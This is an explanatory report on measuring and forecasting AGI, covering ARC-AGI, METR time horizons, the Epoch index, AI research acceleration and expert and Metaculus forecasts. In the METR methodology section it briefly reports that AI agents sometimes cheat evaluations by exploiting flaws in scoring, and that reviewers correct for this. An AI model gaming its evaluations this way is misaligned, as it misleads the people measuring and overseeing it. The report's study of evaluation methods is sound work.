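Small specialised systems show more clearly that a high score doesn't prove generality. A network with seven million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, close to the best commercial model's result a year earlier. Nobody would call either network general, so a high score is evidence of general ability only if the system can also do many other things.

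GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September, but a month later Epoch AI's office trial found that this success didn't carry over to whole jobs. An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a person less than ten minutes, has fixed rules and clearly ends when the player wins. It doesn't test whether a system can remember a client's instructions from months earlier or notice that a project's original goal was a mistake.

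### The dispute over moving goalposts

The foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but pointed out that the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

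A common complaint is that this moves the goalposts, because testers name a different missing ingredient whenever AI passes a test of the last one. ARC Prize's own publicity gives the complaint some force. When the foundation released the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If a large gap between human and AI scores proved that AGI hadn't arrived, it seems unfair to say that closing the gap proves nothing.

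There is no logical contradiction, though. If AGI must be able to learn any skill that a human can, then a single skill it can't learn is enough to rule it out, while success at 135 games leaves all the other skills untested. But a failure rules out AGI only if the AI had a fair chance to pass, and this is the weak point in the foundation's case. GPT-5.6's score on the public games nearly tripled when it could remember its own reasoning, so the low scores of early 2026 were partly due to the harness.

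The foundation also said in advance that it would keep changing the target. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". On this view, each benchmark is an attempt to find such tasks, and each one that AI passes removes a possible explanation for the gap between AI and people. Results on ARC-AGI-1 made it implausible that AI could only repeat patterns from its training data. Results on ARC-AGI-2 made it implausible that AI couldn't combine several unfamiliar rules, and results on ARC-AGI-3 made it implausible, at least in small games, that AI couldn't explore a new environment and discover the goal for itself.

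This is a good defence of the series as research, because it leaves a shorter list of things that AI might still lack, but it is less satisfactory as a definition of AGI. Alberto asks how many more versions there can be, and nobody can say. If designers fail to invent another suitable task, that might mean none exists, or only that they ran out of ideas. A government or company therefore couldn't use Chollet's criterion as a trigger, though it could use a score on a particular version, with the harness specified.

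The next version may test whether Chollet's criterion, tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, still holds. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. As recently as January 2026, Chollet and colleagues considered it science fiction for machines to produce paradigm-shifting innovations efficiently, and most people can't produce them either. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that ordinary testers also struggle to find, it will no longer meet the criterion, and the complaint about goalposts will be justified. Chollet's gap between humans and AI will remain if ordinary people can pass the test easily and the best models can't.

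## How long can AI work alone, and how much AI research can it do?

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, whereas much paid work takes days or weeks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Many forecasters use time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do AI research.

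A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. The AI usually finishes those tasks several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

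An AI agent then attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon, where P is 0.8, is H divided by 4^(1/b).

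If H is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is only one hour, so someone who needs fairly reliable work can delegate only tasks much shorter than the headline 10 hours. The 99 per cent horizon on the same curve is about 17 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The curve also doesn't show how much a model's reliability varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for those, whatever its horizon.

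### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated it with a larger set of tasks and gives the first five results below. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

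| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
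| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The last row reflects METR's 20 November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week figure is only approximate, because it is a journalist's description of METR's result from the news site The Information. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites it, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

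In September the Chinese business site Huxiu had given much lower figures for Astra in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026): 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A drop of that size between the two reliability levels is realistic, as the example with b = 0.6 shows. But METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, so Huxiu may have attributed an older model's result to Astra.

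Forecasters often extrapolate the horizon to a month of work, which is about 167 hours if a working year has 2,000. In December 2025 the best measured model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Getting from 5 to 167 hours takes about five doublings, which would take until November 2028 if each takes seven months, or until August 2027 if each takes four.

Progress so far has been faster than either trend. By September 2026, nine months later, the horizon would be about 12 hours on the slower trend and about 24 on the faster one. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in those nine months. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in spring 2027.

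The starting point is uncertain, though. The doubling time since Opus 4.5 is about 2.4 months if that model was really at 2.8 hours, and about five months if it was at 12 hours. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, which can alter the trend by itself. When it enlarged the task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models.

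### How far to trust the hours

The trend is more reliable than any single number in it. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A large systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

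The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The best models could do all but a few of the tasks, so small choices in the analysis mattered more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The November update added much longer tasks, which should improve measurements at the top of the range, although such tasks are also the most expensive to time people on.

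A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for them than tasks of two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing that easier range, but this can't explain the growth since then.

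The more important limits come from the kind of tasks used, which are mostly programming tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score. People also do them without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

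In November METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An extrapolated horizon of 10 hours would therefore correspond to about 18 minutes at OpenAI.

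Some gap is to be expected, because METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The extrapolated horizons also come from Naam's conversion of a different index, not from METR's own measurements. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether this will continue. If it does, the forecasts are wrong about the pace as well as the starting point, which would be much harder to correct for.

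The hours also don't cover jobs that never end. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without thinking about them, and lost $62,000 in four months. Each of those decisions, taken by itself, would be a very short task.

Working alone for longer isn't always better. In a demonstration, OpenAI had Astra and an earlier model each build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked for 13 minutes without asking any questions and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Most managers would prefer an employee who asks first, though OpenAI chose the example.

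### Why many forecasters track AI research

An AI that could do everything a company's AI researchers do, but couldn't run a shop, would fall short of most definitions of AGI. It could still help build a successor that can run shops, and do it faster than people would. Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Automating AI research is also a narrower event than AGI. It happens in a few companies whose work is mostly digital, so forecasters don't have to decide which of the world's tasks to count.

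The drawback is that outsiders can't see it happening. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track it, but may each hesitate to share figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. They recommend that companies record the data in a standard format now, in case they need to share it later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its forecasts around this process. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a more formal forecast, the AI Futures Model, that December. Time horizons are an important input to both. The group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. These are the main milestones in the AI Futures Model:

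| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding at a leading AI company, so that it could replace the whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, including choosing which experiments to run, at least as well as the best researchers |
| AI that dominates top experts | Virtually every cognitive task at least as well as the top human experts |
| ASI | Virtually every cognitive task, beating the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat a typical professional |

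*AI 2027* called its version of the first milestone a "superhuman coder", and also required the AI to be faster than the best human coder and cheap enough to run in many copies. AGI isn't on the list. The third milestone is the closest to it, but is much stricter than definitions that compare AI with an ordinary adult, or even a typical professional. Other forecasters have adopted the same approach. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), in early 2026 a METR researcher published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model that predicts only when AI will do nearly all AI research.

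Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, prefers to grade AI systems by how much they speed up research staff. An AI is at the 3x or 10x level if it is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three or ten times as fast, respectively. This avoids arguments about whether the AI has "replaced" anybody, since a system that does 95 per cent of a job and one that does all of it can be at similar levels.

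Greenblatt's levels measure labour, so they don't directly measure how fast AI improves. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and employees working at triple speed would still have the same number of chips. A company at the 3x level would therefore probably progress less than three times as fast. The levels are also hard to measure, because nobody can run the comparison company whose staff work at triple speed.

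In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to reach these goals. OpenAI didn't publish a test for either goal, so whether it met the first is a matter of judgment.

There is a good case that OpenAI had an AI intern by its September deadline, if an intern is someone who carries out well-defined assignments. Astra, released that month, could do about half of the programming tasks that take a professional a week. But people also expect an intern to hand in work that a supervisor can use. Astra produced no such work on any of Epoch AI's 11 office tasks, and METR's researchers found no use for the evaluations that models designed. So in September OpenAI had an AI that could do an intern's coding, but probably not the rest of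 the job.

### A scale without a finish line

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Its main use is to measure how fast AI is improving, and unlike the milestones above, it has no end point.

Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

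score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. A 2023 model and a 2025 model can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both sets of benchmarks. When one benchmark becomes saturated, harder ones can replace it on the same scale.

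Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress.

No number on the index means "AGI" or "as good as a human". This avoids arguments about moving goalposts, but makes the index awkward to plan around. A government could promise to act when a model reaches 190, but it wouldn't know what such a model could do. Hong's office tests also showed that a high score doesn't guarantee useful work.

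A point on the index isn't a natural unit like an hour, either. The formula determines whether the step from 169 to 174 is as large as the step from 130 to 135. Any claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" on the index relies on those steps being equal.

### Does faster coding mean faster research?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a team's time, and choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 per cent of the time it used to, so the team works only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. Faster coding may also just lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

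Sceptics can point to the results on judgment, such as METR's failed test designs, to Naam's data from inside the companies, and to where AI has improved most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding correct solutions. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because its value may take months to emerge.

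*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested one kind of research judgment by giving models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so coding skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, meaning it needed less than half as much to get equally far. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

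This is strong evidence against the idea that choosing experiments will remain a human bottleneck. Efficiency also matters a great deal if chips are the limit, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments in effect has twice as many chips. But the tasks in *TasteVal* came with a goal, while METR's researchers wanted something different, a new evaluation that they would find useful. Models may now be better than experts at working out how to reach a given goal but still be poor at deciding which goals are worth having.

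The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

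That is more than many people in the field expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in the company's safety policy.

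The estimate is still fragile. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, and different ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the rate was 1.4 times the earlier one. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Based on public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in pace.

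Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but the redactions leave readers to rely on the index and METR's word. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to say that the redactions mattered, so its word deserves some weight.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks measure. It is evidence against the claim that faster coding doesn't speed up research, but it doesn't show that AI is improving more quickly at open-ended judgment, where it fell short in METR's November tests. AI could speed up research that makes models better at checkable problems while doing little for research that would improve their judgment about what to work on. A clearer sign of a general speed-up would be if results on tests like METR's evaluation-design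 task started improving as quickly as the time horizon has.

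## How much do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

In 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in 2027 and a more capable one in 2030, while a panel of experts forecast AGI for 2050. People still quote 2047 and 2116, two dates from a 2023 survey. These dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are forecasting different events.

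### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part. One group forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

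| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines could do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 50 per cent dates come from an average of the respondents' forecasts, not from a typical researcher's forecast. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so the survey would report 2040 even though only one of the three gave that year a 50 per cent chance.

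The 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to make sense of. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. But every survey in the series has shown a gap of more than 60 years. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), collected forecasts from 352 researchers, who together gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

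Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list differences between the two sets of questions. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The occupations they named most often were in computer and mathematical work, where AI has since improved fastest. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

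Another possibility is that respondents thought FAOL required businesses to adopt the machines, even though both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe FAOL as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", and if they misread the question, some respondents probably did too. The RAND researchers also take their definition of HLMI from a different survey, in which machines only have to do most professions as well as a typical human. Under RAND's definitions, 69 years could be the time between machines being able to do most jobs and machines having taken over all of them, but under the survey's actual wording the gap looks more like an inconsistency.

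The way a question is asked can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. A randomly chosen half of the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's 50 per cent date was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34 years away.

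Given these problems, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers and reporting a range. The result is a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range shows the surveyed researchers' uncertainty much better than the single year 2047 does.

All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median answer of about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. That is a good reason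 not to quote either survey as the current view of AI researchers, though it doesn't tell us how wrong 2047 is for HLMI, since a machine can prove theorems without being able to do every task.

### What would settle the Metaculus questions?

Metaculus avoids vague terms by publishing resolution criteria, the conditions for settling a forecasting question. In its two main AGI questions, Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily. The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses tasks that at least some humans can do.

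| | Weakly general AI | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark |
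| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Winograd schemas test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, several models had already scored above 86 per cent on MMLU by 2024, so it is unlikely to delay the resolution of the stronger question for long.

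The SAT condition is harder to meet than it looks because the system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. The mathematics in the SAT, an American university entrance exam, is itself trivial for a system that can solve open research problems. Users of a separate prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, argued that every current language model has probably seen SAT questions, and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. According to one user, the market's creator decided to rely on expert consensus rather than the strict criteria. The same system could therefore count as "weak AGI" in one forecast but not in the other.

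Google DeepMind's levels and the AGI Score both leave out physical tasks, so a system could qualify as AGI under either scheme while the stronger Metaculus question stayed open because robot hands weren't good enough to assemble the model car. Conversely, Longterm Wiki notes that a system might pass all four Metaculus tests and still not be able to work independently enough to replace people. None of the tests involves managing a project for several weeks, for example.

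Sarma and colleagues think that concrete criteria probably make prediction markets' dates earlier than surveys' dates, because narrow targets are easier to hit. That seems right for most of the conditions, but the training-data rule and the model car could make the dates later, because they might delay a positive answer until long after most people agreed that AGI existed.

In early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2026, but a listing from the following year put it at June 2028. The latest available figures, from some time after mid-May 2026, give a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. AI was improving quickly throughout this period, so the later dates probably reflect doubts about whether anyone would meet the exact conditions and run the tests.

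The median forecast for the stronger question has mostly moved earlier. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, and by February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In the later listing, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle 50% of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Both questions were still open.

A third Metaculus question shows how little the labels mean without their definitions. Its forecasters expected superintelligence to follow weak AGI by 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stronger kind of AGI. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

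### A panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project with monthly surveys. When the project launched, the institute said the panel included over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI using an unusually strict definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

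The word "every" is the most demanding part. If AI beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched an average psychotherapist, it wouldn't qualify. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whichever occupation turns out to be hardest for AI. Fixing the comparison at 2025 at least keeps the standard from rising as people use AI to do better work.

The median expert gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent, half of 80 per cent. On the same assumption, the experts' date for a 75 per cent chance was 2065. A simple interpolation suggests that AGI becomes more likely than not, without the assumption, around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions,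 but it shows that an "AGI by 2050" headline would leave out the important assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

The forecast is also unusual in counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. This avoids Metaculus' trouble with SAT papers, because panellists can ignore a technicality. But they can also apply their own ideas of AGI, and even the institute's summary is inconsistent. A footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, whereas the main text requires it to beat the 90th percentile.

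An earlier question about scenarios for 2030 had caused confusion for a similar reason. It asked what share of panellists would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 20 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute revised the report and its *Introducing LEAP* post.

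### Errors about AI itself

Forecasters who predict a benchmark score can't blame a miss on how AGI is defined. In October 2026, Todd compared such forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everybody had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. But company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, it was best to expect it in six to 18.

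Some of the misses were large. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd thinks the forecasts were too low partly because forecasters doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly because they thought in percentage points, when a rise from 10 to 20 per cent may take no more progress than one from 2 to 4.

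The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show the disagreement about pace especially clearly. When the spring survey opened, the best model could do tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2030. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 even at the older, slower rate of one every seven months. The experts must have either expected progress to slow considerably or not done this calculation.

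Forecasters did better at predicting AI's effects on work and the economy. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the figure was 5.7 per cent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities will improve without being equally wrong about how quickly society will change.

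Todd's review covers only forecasts that Todd selected, including Todd's own. Forecasters in another survey did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The one clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This group expected more progress on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 than most of the institute's panel expected by the end of 2026, so the two groups disagreed about the pace of progress even though they used the same benchmark.

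The panel's misses make its 2050 date less credible, but they don't establish the right date. Many of Todd's examples come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while the panel's AGI must master every desk job. It would therefore be too simple to move the date earlier by however much the panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

### What forecasters dispute under a fixed definition

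Sarma and colleagues claim that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. The evidence supports this, though one of their examples is weaker than it seems. They cite the 69-year gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL as an effect of definitions, but the two definitions describe nearly the same event, so the gap is better evidence that people answer inconsistently. The two Metaculus questions are a better example, because forecasters on the same site expect the harder set of conditions to be met three years later, a plausible effect of changing the definition.

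Experts' forecasts differ widely even when the wording is identical. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

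Discussion doesn't necessarily bring forecasts closer together. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating catastrophic risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, although fewer than 60 people answered that question. By 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a slightly earlier date than the experts, 2047 compared with 2050. The two exercises defined the event differently and involved different people, but within each one both groups forecast the same event. According to Longterm Wiki, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have also used different assumptions in the same model and reached different dates.

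In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between Anthropic's staff and the American public. Ninety-one per cent of staff said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. People may differ over what counts as "Nobel-level", but that is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap. The staff see unreleased models and use AI more effectively in their own work. They also have a stake in the company's success, so their confidence might reflect better information, wishful thinking or both.

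In both of the survey's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do, rather than about the consequences if it could.

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions. One is whether scaling up and gradually improving today's systems can produce AGI. Dario Amodei expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that a different design is needed. Amodei and LeCun could therefore agree on a definition of AGI and still forecast very different dates.

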